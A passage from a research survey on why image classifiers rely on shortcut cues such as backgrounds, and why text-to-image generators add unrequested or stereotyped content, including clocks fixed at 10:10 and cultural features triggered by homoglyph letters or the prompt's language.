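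These networks lost no accuracy by ignoring the vehicles, because the digits were always right. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of a flaw in the learning itself, because its simple cue was sometimes wrong. Shah and colleagues made lists of 50 numbers in which one number predicted the label by a simple rule that was right 95% of the time, while each of the others predicted it perfectly by a more complicated rule. Small networks reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, but dropped to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple number. When the simple number was removed from the data, the same networks learned the complicated rules and scored 100%. A perfect learner would have used those rules from the start, so the networks' errors in this experiment came from how they learned.

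Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are usually simple. This seems plausible for the difference between a forest and an ocean, but they did not test it on ordinary photographs.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is a description of what networks end up learning. Gradient starvation is a mechanism that could produce it. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, point out that once a network classifies an example correctly by one feature, that example contributes very little to learning any other. This follows from the cross-entropy loss. The strength with which an example pushes up the score of its correct label is

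$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y} = 1 - p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network already gives to that label. At a probability of 0.5 the push is 0.5, and at 0.99 it is 0.01.

Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds has learned only the backgrounds, and gives 0.99 to whichever label the background suggests. The 4,555 ordinary pictures now push with a strength of only 0.01 each, about 46 in total, so the network learns little about birds from them. The 240 exceptions push with 0.99 each, about 238 in total, which could still lead the network to learn about the birds. But it can also fit those 240 pictures by memorising them.

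Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although the resulting boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding several standard safeguards against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. The researchers also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, strengthening the stronger of two linked features reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

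Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test, where a standard network scored 23.7%. However, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could match the label at most 75% of the time. Colour was therefore the better evidence in training, and by the argument from log-odds a perfect learner would have failed the test too. The more useful result is that a network with a penalty on large scores reached 68.4%. It had learned the shapes as well as the colour, so the training data contained enough information to learn both. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test data to help choose the strength of the penalty, which probably makes that figure too high.

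Training a classifier on images that contain an accidental cue is like teaching a network chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that follows the arrows gets every move in the book right, so nothing in the training drives it to learn chess.

### Geometric and statistical skews

In both of these accounts, the accidental cue has an advantage because it is easier to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether networks would use the context even without that advantage. They studied tasks in which the core feature always predicts the correct label and a linear boundary on that feature is enough to separate the classes, while the context predicts the correct label only most of the time.

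A linear classifier should eventually learn to ignore the background if each photograph is reduced to two numbers, +1 or −1 for the animal and +1 or −1 for the background. All photographs then fall on four points. The boundary farthest from all of them, called the maximum-margin boundary, uses only the animal, even if 99% of the cows stand on grass. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches this boundary if training goes on long enough.

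Real photographs of cows don't all fall on one point. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more examples a linear classifier has to separate by the core feature, the larger its weights have to be, probably because a larger set contains more difficult examples. Finding the maximum-margin boundary amounts to finding the smallest weights that keep every example a fixed distance from the boundary. A classifier could use the animal for all the photographs, which takes core weights of some size $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. It could also use the background for the many ordinary photographs and the animal only for the few exceptions, which takes much smaller core weights, $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$, plus a weight on the background. The second solution is usually cheaper. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew, and prove that the weight on the background, $w_{\text{sp}}$, lies between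 two limits:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

If the exceptions need only a hundredth of the core weights that the whole set needs, then $r = 0.01$ and the background has a weight of at least 0.8. Reversing the background then shifts the score by at least 1.6, which is enough to overturn a correct answer with a margin of 1. If the exceptions need core weights as large as the whole set does, then $r = 1$ and the upper limit on the background's weight is 0, so the classifier does not favour the usual background.

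A statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start the classifier has learned nothing, so every example pushes the weights equally hard. If the background matches the label in 95% of examples, those examples push its weight up and the other 5% push it down, for a net push of 0.9. The animal always matches the label, so its weight gets a push of 1. The classifier therefore starts out relying on the background almost as much as on the animal. Later steps can correct this, but they shrink as the loss shrinks. The background's influence relative to the animal's falls only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 halves it.

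To test the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made an ordinary and an exceptional copy of every training image, so that the accidental feature was not correlated with the label. They then repeated the ordinary copies until there were ten for each exceptional one. Repeating images doesn't change the geometry of the data, so only the proportions changed. The networks trained on the repeated images relied more on the accidental feature, for handwritten digits and for small photographs of objects.

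### Availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the image). Some reliance on context can be optimal, so they first work out how much a statistically perfect classifier would rely on the less predictive feature and count only the excess as bias.

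In one experiment, a ResNet-18 classified images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label. When the circle was much larger than the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle, even when its colour was less reliable than the square's. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than objects do, so their size alone may give them an advantage.

Hermann and colleagues then went back to the pasted birds, keeping the bird 99% predictive and varying how predictive the background was across training sets. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much faster than the perfect classifier's would have. Accuracy rose again when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour. This is direct evidence that the networks rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds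 are easy to use, and not just because they are often right.

On artificial data, linear models showed almost no such bias. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased.

### Rare objects

So far both labels in the cow example have been equally common. If one is rarer, its rarity counts as evidence against it:

$$\text{total log-odds} = \text{log-odds from frequency} + \text{from the object} + \text{from the context}$$

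The Waterbirds training set has about three landbirds for every waterbird. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds, while only 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds. A classifier that starts from these frequencies needs evidence of more than 62 to 1 from the bird itself to recognise a waterbird on land, but only 6 to 1 to recognise a landbird on water.

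A network also has fewer chances to learn what a rare object looks like, so the object itself provides weaker evidence. If the core cue in the cow example is right only 60% of the time, its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41. When the cues disagree, the best predictor then follows the context with 93% confidence instead of 68%. This may be why Google's service labelled a hand-held thermometer "gun" in 2020.

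Gradient descent adds to the disadvantage. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way in which the most frequent features of a class slow down the learning of the least frequent ones. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that the disadvantage can remain after training has finished. They analysed linear networks trained on data that falls into clusters, such as landbirds on land and waterbirds on land. In the simplest case, where the clusters lie at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight of the feature that identifies cluster $k$ has the size

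$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. With the shares from Waterbirds and a variance of 1, landbirds on land (73% of the data) get a weight of 0.42 and waterbirds on land (1.2%) get 0.012. If the images within each cluster were nearly identical, both weights would be close to 1. Rarity therefore does its damage in combination with variety, because a few examples of a varied group say little about the rest. This doesn't contradict the finding that linear models have almost no availability bias, because Hermann and colleagues varied how strongly a feature appears in the input, not how many examples have it.

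A group can also be rare because it makes up a small share of the data, even if it has many examples. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, contains 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training pictures, about 25 times the number of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Yet when Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair, it was right for only 40% of the blond men in the test, compared with 95% on average. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, a network can do worse on one group just because that group is more complex to learn.

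### Learning rate and architecture

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step of training. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether a high rate makes networks rely more on accidental cues. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a small white square to every training image, whose position indicated the label. Networks trained with a high learning rate relied more on the square than those trained with a low one. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high learning rates made networks rely less on accidental cues, across several datasets and types of network.

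The likely reason for the difference is that the white square was never wrong, while between 2.5% and 10% of the training images in Barsbey and colleagues' artificial datasets were exceptions. Their explanation of the benefit depends on those exceptions. High learning rates make a network's scores grow quickly. Early in training, when the network still follows the accidental cue, it is therefore very confident, and very confident mistakes are expensive. If the label that the cue suggests is ahead by $m$ points, the loss is

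$$\ln(1+e^{-m})\ \text{on an ordinary image} \qquad \ln(1+e^{m})\ \text{on an exception}$$

Suppose 5% of the images are exceptions. With a lead of 2 points, they account for 47% of the total loss, and with a lead of 6 points, 99%. The exceptions then dominate training and push the network away from the shortcut before it can memorise them. In line with this, Barsbey and colleagues found that the networks in which exceptions had at some point made up the largest share of the loss were the most accurate on test images where the cue didn't help. If the cue is never wrong, there are no exceptions to push the network away from it. Nobody seems to have tested this reconciliation directly, for instance by adding a few misplaced squares to Suhail and Sethi's images.

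Results on architecture conflict as well. Suhail and Sethi compared convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, with vision transformers, which can relate every patch of the image to every other. The transformers relied most on the white square and the convolutional networks least. In a follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) reported that transformers without information about each patch's position ignored the real content of the images almost entirely. These experiments used small benchmark images. On Waterbirds, *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) found no significant difference in worst-group accuracy between the best convolutional network and the best transformer, contrary to an earlier claim that transformers do better. Newer designs of both kinds did better than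 older ones. Which type of network does better evidently depends on the data and the training method.

### What the theories leave open

Most of the proofs apply to networks much simpler than those used in practice. Nagarajan and colleagues' theorems are about linear classifiers, as are those of Lim and colleagues. Shah and colleagues' proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and Pezeshki and colleagues study very wide networks that behave almost linearly, with two labels and two features. All four groups also ran experiments with deeper networks, and the results mostly agree with the theory. However, Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks to fail in many other ways too.

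A more basic difficulty is deciding in advance which features count as simple or available. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature and so relied on partly artificial images, whose features researchers know because they put them there. With ordinary photographs, people tend to call a cue easy after finding that a network uses it. Availability also depends on what a network has already learned. For instance, the classifier built on CLIP relied on planted words, while the one built on DINOv2 did not rely on the same words. Lim and colleagues propose a way to measure availability inside a trained network, which could make the idea easier to test.

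The theories also differ on what happens to a core feature that a network doesn't use. If gradient starvation is complete, the network never learns the feature. In the geometric account, the feature is available from the start, but the network gives it too little weight. The network's answers look the same in both cases, though researchers can try to tell them apart by retraining only the last layer.

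Finally, all these theories assume that training supplies one correct label per image. CLIP and the image generators learn from captions, which may name the accidental feature as well as the object. The argument from log-odds should still apply to them, and some of the reasoning about gradients should apply to CLIP, because its loss has the same form as a classifier's. A diffusion model has a different loss and has to generate the whole picture, including the background.

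## Why generated images contain things nobody asked for

A prompt describes only a small part of a picture. "A duck" doesn't mention the background, the light or the camera angle, but a text-to-image model has to produce all of them. The squared-error loss used in training determines how a well-trained model fills in these details. The loss is lowest when the network predicts the average of all the noise that could have produced a given noisy image, weighted by how probable each possibility is for that caption. A network that did this perfectly would generate images in the same proportions as its training data. If 90% of the training pictures captioned "a duck" show water, 90% of the images it generates for that caption would show water too.

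Relying on water can make a classifier fail to recognise a duck on a lawn, but the same association is less of a problem in a generator. This is because training rewards the generator for adding water to "a duck", and most users will be content with the picture. Huberman and colleagues report that "a duck" almost always produces water and "a polar bear" produces snow. The addition is an error when it contradicts the prompt, such as a night sky behind a wolf howling "at midday".

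### Added and omitted content

Most tests of image generators check whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) argues that these tests miss whatever the model adds. It calls the additions hallucinations and divides them into objects (oranges in "a bowl of apples"), attributes (a doctor always shown as a man) and relations (a leash always linking "a man and a dog").

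The paper argues for a definition and contains no experiments. Its formal definition is too broad, because it counts any object the prompt doesn't name as a hallucination, including the table under a bowl. A picture of a doctor has to show somebody, so a single picture of a male doctor isn't evidence that the model associates doctors with men. The paper's examples suggest a better criterion, since they describe what a model draws "consistently" or "always". Testing for that requires generating many images from the same prompt and counting how often the unrequested detail appears.

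Adding something the prompt didn't ask for can also make a model leave out something it did. If the prompt asks for a wolf at midday and the model puts a night sky behind the wolf, the image can't also show midday.

### Contextual contradiction

Huberman and colleagues call this conflict a contextual contradiction. Concept A contextually contradicts concept B when the model associates A with a concept C that is incompatible with B. In the wolf prompt, A is the howling wolf, B is midday and C is night. Wolves can howl at noon, so the prompt doesn't contradict itself. A prompt for a girl who smiles and frowns at the same time would be a direct contradiction, because no picture could show both.

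Huberman and colleagues used attention maps to get a first idea of how this happens. Besides the link from "howling" to the moon, they found that "dragon" influenced flames in a prompt that didn't mention fire. For "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" acted on the area around the woman's hand, but "writing" had larger weights there, and the model failed to replace the pen with a dart. These maps cover only a few prompts, though, and a large attention weight doesn't prove that a word caused an object to appear.

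Better evidence comes from changing the prompt partway through generation. A diffusion model fixes the layout and main areas of colour in its first steps, and later steps add detail but can't undo the layout. In those first steps the grid is nearly pure noise, so the network relies mostly on the prompt and what usually accompanies it. With the wolf prompt, the network's early predictions of the finished image already showed night and a moon.

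Huberman and colleagues then ran the early steps with a dog and a bird in place of the wolf and the bat, and switched to the original prompt afterwards. The finished picture showed a wolf and a bat in daylight. In another attempt they replaced the bat with a rat, which doesn't fly. The early steps left no flying object in the layout, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings. So the model could draw the wolf at midday, and the original prompt produced a night scene only if it was used while the layout was forming. The swap replaced both animals at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of the wolf from that of the bat.

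To test this on more prompts, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, write up to three successive prompts for each picture. They used *Whoops!*, an existing set of 500 prompts that defy common sense; a subset of 100 especially hard prompts from *Whoops!*; and ContraBench, a set of 40 contextual contradictions that ChatGPT proposed and people filtered. GPT-4o also graded how well each image matched its prompt, on a scale from 20 to 100.

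| Model | Simple prompts | *Whoops!* | Hard subset | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 93.5 | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1 with successive prompts | 93.1 | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | – | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with successive prompts | – | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

The low scores in the last two columns can't show how often the problem occurs, because the researchers chose those prompts for their difficulty. The gains are more informative, since the image model is the same with and without the successive prompts. GPT-4o graded pictures it had helped to make, which could have biased its scores, but 61 human participants agreed with it. They judged the new method's image closer to the prompt in 81% of comparisons with plain FLUX.1. The method still failed on some prompts, and Huberman and colleagues attributed a third of the failures they analysed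 to the image model itself, which could not produce a man jumping into an empty swimming pool even from well-chosen successive prompts.

### How guidance exaggerates typical content

Guidance can make typical additions more common than they are in the training data. The network's noise prediction is, apart from a scale factor, the direction in which the logarithm of the image's probability falls fastest. Adding and subtracting predictions therefore amounts to multiplying and dividing probabilities. With $\gamma = 1 + w$, where $w$ is the strength in Ho and Salimans's formula, the guided prediction aims at the density

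$$p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\, p(x)^{1-\gamma} \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common an image is regardless of the prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how well the prompt fits the image. The second form follows from Bayes' rule. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives sampling without guidance, and each further increase of 1 in $\gamma$ multiplies an image's weight by $p(c \mid x)$ again.

Suppose that, without guidance, 60% of the images for "a howling wolf" have a moon, and that these images fit the prompt three times as well as the ones without. At $\gamma = 2$ the share with a moon becomes

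$$\frac{0.6 \times 3}{0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1} = \frac{1.8}{2.2} \approx 82\%$$

At $\gamma = 4$ guidance counts the fit to the prompt three extra times, so the factor is 27 instead of 3 and the share of images with a moon is 98%. Guidance exaggerates anything the model has learned to treat as a sign of the prompt, which may include a moon behind a wolf. It does not favour content just because it is common. If images with and without a moon fitted the prompt equally well, the share would stay at 60% however high the setting.

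Real samplers only approximate this calculation. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that two standard sampling procedures produce different results under guidance, and that neither produces the density above. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the sampler combines two already noisy densities at each step, which gives a different result from combining the clean densities and then adding noise. Less controversially, guidance concentrates images on the most typical kinds and suppresses rare ones, according to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026).

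The guidance setting affects details that users may never think about. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) found that the share of women in FLUX.2's pictures of various occupations differed by 15.9 percentage points between the guidance settings with the highest and lowest shares.

### Concept association bias

Sometimes a word in the prompt seems to have no effect on the image. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) found that when Stable Diffusion 3 was given prompts such as "Earth is a purple planet", it either left out the requested colour or failed to apply it to the Earth. The paper calls this concept association bias, meaning that a concept is tied to its usual attributes strongly enough to override the prompt. Tang and colleagues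 had used the term in 2023, in *When Are Lemons Purple?*, for models that match images with text.

The bias is strongest for things that exist in only one form, such as the Earth, the Mona Lisa or the Eiffel Tower. This is what one would expect from the way these models learn, because the training data contains ducks without water but hardly any Earths that aren't blue. Won and colleagues state the failure formally. If $A$ is the object and $b$ the requested attribute, the model has ignored $b$ when

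$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x \mid A, b)\,\big\|\,p(x \mid A)\big) \approx 0$$

that is, when the images for "purple Earth" and for "Earth" have practically the same distribution.

Won and colleagues' remedy uses the text encoder, which processes a prompt in a series of layers and normally passes on only the last layer's output. They also took the first layer's output, scaled it down to a fifth and added it to the final embedding during the early denoising steps, without retraining anything. They tested this on 504 prompts they wrote about 32 planets, landmarks and artworks, such as "Cotton Earth" and "Knitted Mona Lisa". They scored each image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

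Stable Diffusion 3's overall score rose from 0.625 to 0.707. The largest gain was for landmarks made of unusual materials (0.525 to 0.716), while scores for ordinary subjects in the style of a famous artwork, such as "Starry-Night-style person", barely rose (0.733 to 0.736). The older Stable Diffusion 2.1 improved only from 0.596 to 0.621, and its score for landmarks made of unusual materials fell slightly, from 0.516 to 0.514. The remedy can also add unrequested features, as when it turned Big Ben to clay and made the background look like clay too.

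Won and colleagues explain the gains with an argument from information theory. The encoder computes an early state $c_h$ from the prompt $Y$, and the final embedding $c_f$ from that early state. Processing can discard information about the prompt but can't create any, so

$$I(Y; c_h) \ge I(Y; c_f)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They conclude that the early state can restore details that the final embedding has lost.

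The inequality is a theorem, but it allows the two sides to be equal, and they probably are nearly equal. An encoder loses information in this sense only when different prompts produce the same embedding, and it would be surprising if "Earth is a purple planet" and "Earth is a planet" did. If more information always made a better input, the raw text would be the best input of all. Won and colleagues' argument also requires that a richer embedding lead to a richer image. They assume this and offer experiments in support, but the results don't fit the assumption well. The early state contains at least as much information as the final embedding, yet using it alone lowered Stable Diffusion 3's score for ordinary subjects in the style of a famous artwork from 0.733 to 0.693.

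More likely, "purple" is still present in the final embedding, but in a form that has only a weak effect on the denoiser. Won and colleagues found, for an example prompt, that the embeddings of individual words become less distinct in deeper layers. Adding some of the early state would then strengthen a signal that was already there. Under either explanation, the encoder had encoded the colour even though the picture lacked it.

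### Words that act in two places

Some additions come from the wording of the prompt. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg showed in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) that DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, could give one word two roles in a picture, whereas people reading the same prompt give it one. It could draw both senses of an ambiguous word, so "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced the animal and a baseball bat. A word could also alter an object that it didn't describe, so "a fish and a gold ingot" produced a goldfish.

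In cross-attention, the weights that one region gives to the different words must add up to 1, but any number of regions can draw on the same word. The fish and the ingot can therefore both use "gold" at full strength. If the embedding of "bat" carries traces of both meanings, one region can develop into an animal and another into a piece of sports equipment.

More recent systems still spread attributes beyond the objects they were meant for. When Won and colleagues asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for paisley-patterned Pyramids of Giza, it spread the pattern across the whole image.

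### Unusual prompts in newer models

Image generators used to reliably draw things that the prompt told them to leave out. One Useful Thing's *No elephants*, a blog post from spring 2025, describes how chatbots used to pass a written prompt to a separate image generator. When the prompt asked for a room with no elephants, the generator would respond to the word "elephant" and draw some. Google and OpenAI had just released systems in which the language model produces the image itself, piece by piece, and these could leave the elephants out.

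Results have similarly improved for prompts that ask for objects with unusual parts. In one informal test in November 2024, ChatGPT failed on 11 of the descriptions, even with three attempts at each and an explanation of what was wrong. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) found it "very substantially improved" by July 2025, though still not perfect.

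Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, writing 1,092 scenarios based on school science and social studies. Each scenario has an ordinary version and an altered version, in which some law of the world is different and the prompt describes the visible result. A vision-language model judged the images, and scores ran from 0 to 1. All 14 models scored lower on the altered versions. Nano Banana Pro fell from 0.95 to 0.67 and FLUX.2-dev from 0.81 to 0.42. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a model that did badly on the ordinary version of a scenario automatically got zero for the altered one. This should matter little for Nano Banana Pro, which rarely did badly on the ordinary versions.

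Lei and colleagues also tested how much of the problem comes from particular words by replacing the names of the key objects or attributes with descriptions, which should weaken the names' associations. All ten open models improved, FLUX.2-dev by 0.09 and the others by 0.01 to 0.06. Associations with individual words therefore explain some of these failures, but apparently not most of them.

### Clocks and wine glasses

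Asking for a clock that shows a particular time is a convenient test because anyone can check the result. Advertisements usually show watches at ten past ten, and image generators tend to do the same. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 models in October 2026 with prompts for three clocks side by side. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. These images don't contradict the prompt, just as a picture of a duck doesn't contradict its prompt by adding water.

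Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three were right in 34% of the images, and all three still showed 10:10 in 21%. Describing the position of each hand in words did no better (30% right), but attaching a simple drawing of the three dials raised the figure to 75%. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time | Images fully right, times in digits | Images fully right, with drawing |
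|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.3 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Nine images per cell is a small sample, but repeating the test on a second platform gave similar results for the models available there. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always draws 10:10 when the prompt gives no time, yet it sets clocks correctly on request, so a strong default doesn't have to override the prompt. Ideogram 4.5 has very little bias toward 10:10 but still gets requested times wrong, which means its failures must have some other cause.

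That cause may lie in converting a written time into the angles of the hands. In a trial run by Cazzaniga, one model printed the requested times correctly in the watches' date windows but left the hands at 10:10. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Four older open models placed both hands within 6° of the requested time in fewer than 1% of images. The average error per hand, measured automatically, was about 90°, the error expected if the hands were unrelated to the request. When asked for a given fraction of a pizza or a pie, the same models usually drew a whole one or an ordinary slice, and the amount they drew was unrelated to the amount requested.

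Güzelant and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 10,000 clock images, in which times near 10:10 were rarer than average. With the time written in the prompt, accuracy stayed below 1%. When they supplied the angles of the hands as numbers instead, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which automatic clock reader judged the images. So the model could learn to draw the hands in any position, but not from a written time. If a model gets almost no information about the hands from the words, it can only draw its usual clock, much as a classifier relies on the background when the object is hard to see.

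Wine glasses are a similar case, but the evidence is much weaker. *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, a commentary from Liverpool Hope University, says that image generators asked for a full glass of wine returned a half-filled one every time, and attributes this to the photographs they were trained on. In *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a participant reports that the problem affected DALL-E and seems to have disappeared with the company's next image model. *Follow Up*, a post about a single informal trial of Google's Nano Banana 2, reports that the prompt "full glass of wine" still produced a glass with a gap below the rim. This is partly due to the wording, since a full glass in a restaurant isn't filled to the brim either. A fair test would ask for wine up to the rim and count the results over many images, as Cazzaniga did for clocks.

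## How cultural stereotypes enter a generated image

When a prompt for "a city" names no country, the generator adds architecture, faces and clothes, just as it adds a moon behind a howling wolf. When these additions concern a people or a country, they can become caricatures, and some enter before the image model runs. They can come from a single text character in the prompt, from the prompt's language, or from a language model that rewrites the prompt.

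### One letter from another alphabet

A Latin capital A, a Greek capital alpha and a Cyrillic capital A look the same on a screen, but computers store them as different numbers (U+0041, U+0391 and U+0410). Such lookalikes are called homoglyphs. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) asked DALL-E 2 for "A city in bright sunshine" and got cities in various styles. When they replaced the "A" with a Greek alpha, the cities looked Greek, and two of the four pictures resembled Athens. Replacing it with the Scandinavian letter Å produced waterside cities like Bergen or Trondheim.

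As with the coloured overlay on the hand holding a thermometer, only one thing had changed. But DALL-E 2 started each picture from different random noise, so some of the variation between pictures was chance. For a measurement, Struppek and colleagues turned to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which can start two pictures from the same noise. They wrote 30 short prompts about people, buildings and other subjects such as food and religion, each with an empty slot, as in "A small # town". They generated images with nothing in the slot and with a foreign letter in it. A separate CLIP model then measured how similar each image was to the prompt with the culture spelled out, "A small Greek town". Their measure, Relative Bias, is the average proportional increase in that similarity:

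$$\text{Relative Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tilde x_i, z_i) - S(x_i, z_i)}{S(x_i, z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the prompt that names the culture, $x_i$ is the image made without the letter, $\tilde x_i$ is the image made with it, and $S$ is the cosine similarity. If the town image made without the Greek letter has a similarity of 0.20 to "A small Greek town" and the one made with it has a similarity of 0.25, the Relative Bias is 25%.

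The Greek letter mainly changed buildings. A Korean letter and one used in African languages strongly affected people's appearance, an Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts, and a Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect. The measure depends on what CLIP associates with each culture, so a picture of white columns may well score higher for "Greek" than a picture of an ordinary block of flats in Athens.

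Struppek and colleagues suspected the text encoder. They tested it with an association test that other researchers had adapted from psychology. Take a set $A$ of Latin characters and a set $B$ of Greek ones, and two sets of words, $X$ for Western culture and $Y$ for Greek culture. The test first measures how much closer a word $w$ is to the Latin characters than to the Greek ones:

$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

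It then compares the two sets of words, in units of the standard deviation over all of them:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

An effect size $d$ of 0 means the script isn't associated with the culture. With word sets of equal size, $d$ can't exceed 2.

| Script | CLIP, trained mostly on English | Multilingual CLIP |
|---|---|---|
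| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five values are statistically significant for CLIP, and none are for the multilingual encoder, which learned from text in a hundred languages. A likely reason is that Greek letters are rare in English captions and mostly appear with pictures of Greek things, while in Greek captions they appear with pictures of all kinds of things. The comparison covers only the embeddings, so it doesn't show what a generator built on the multilingual encoder would produce.

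Struppek and colleagues found more direct evidence that the encoder is responsible. They subtracted the embedding of a Latin character from that of a Korean or Arabic one and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The images took on Korean or Arabic features, although the prompt contained no non-Latin characters.

The culture that a letter in a prompt adds to an image depends on the model's training data. The letter ọ, which is used both in Vietnamese and in an alphabet for African languages, made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African.

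Struppek and colleagues also removed the effect by retraining only the encoder, not the image model. They kept one copy of the encoder fixed as a teacher. The other copy learned to give a prompt with a lookalike letter the embedding that the teacher gave to the same prompt in Latin letters, while keeping its embeddings of ordinary prompts unchanged. After 500 training steps, nearly all of the Relative Bias was gone for the five letters used in training. Image quality hardly changed, as the FID, a distance between generated and real images, went from 17.05 to 17.22. The retraining makes the encoder treat five particular characters as equivalent to a Latin "o", but it doesn't remove the general link between scripts and cultures, which other characters could still trigger.

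### The language of the prompt

The letter experiments kept the rest of the prompt in ordinary English, whereas *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) translated whole prompts that already named a nationality. Asked in Finnish for "a photo of a German person", a model will draw a German if it follows the meaning, but something Finnish if it follows the surface form, which here is the language of the prompt.

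Combining 171 cultural identities with three wordings and with "person", "woman" and "man" gave 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers translated these into 13 other languages. Each of seven models then made one image per prompt in each language, about 150,000 in total.

To score an image, Holtermann and colleagues compare it with two averages. One is the average embedding of all images from prompts that named the same identity, whatever the language. The other is the average embedding of all images from prompts in the same language, whatever the identity. The Surface-over-Semantics score is the difference between the two similarities:

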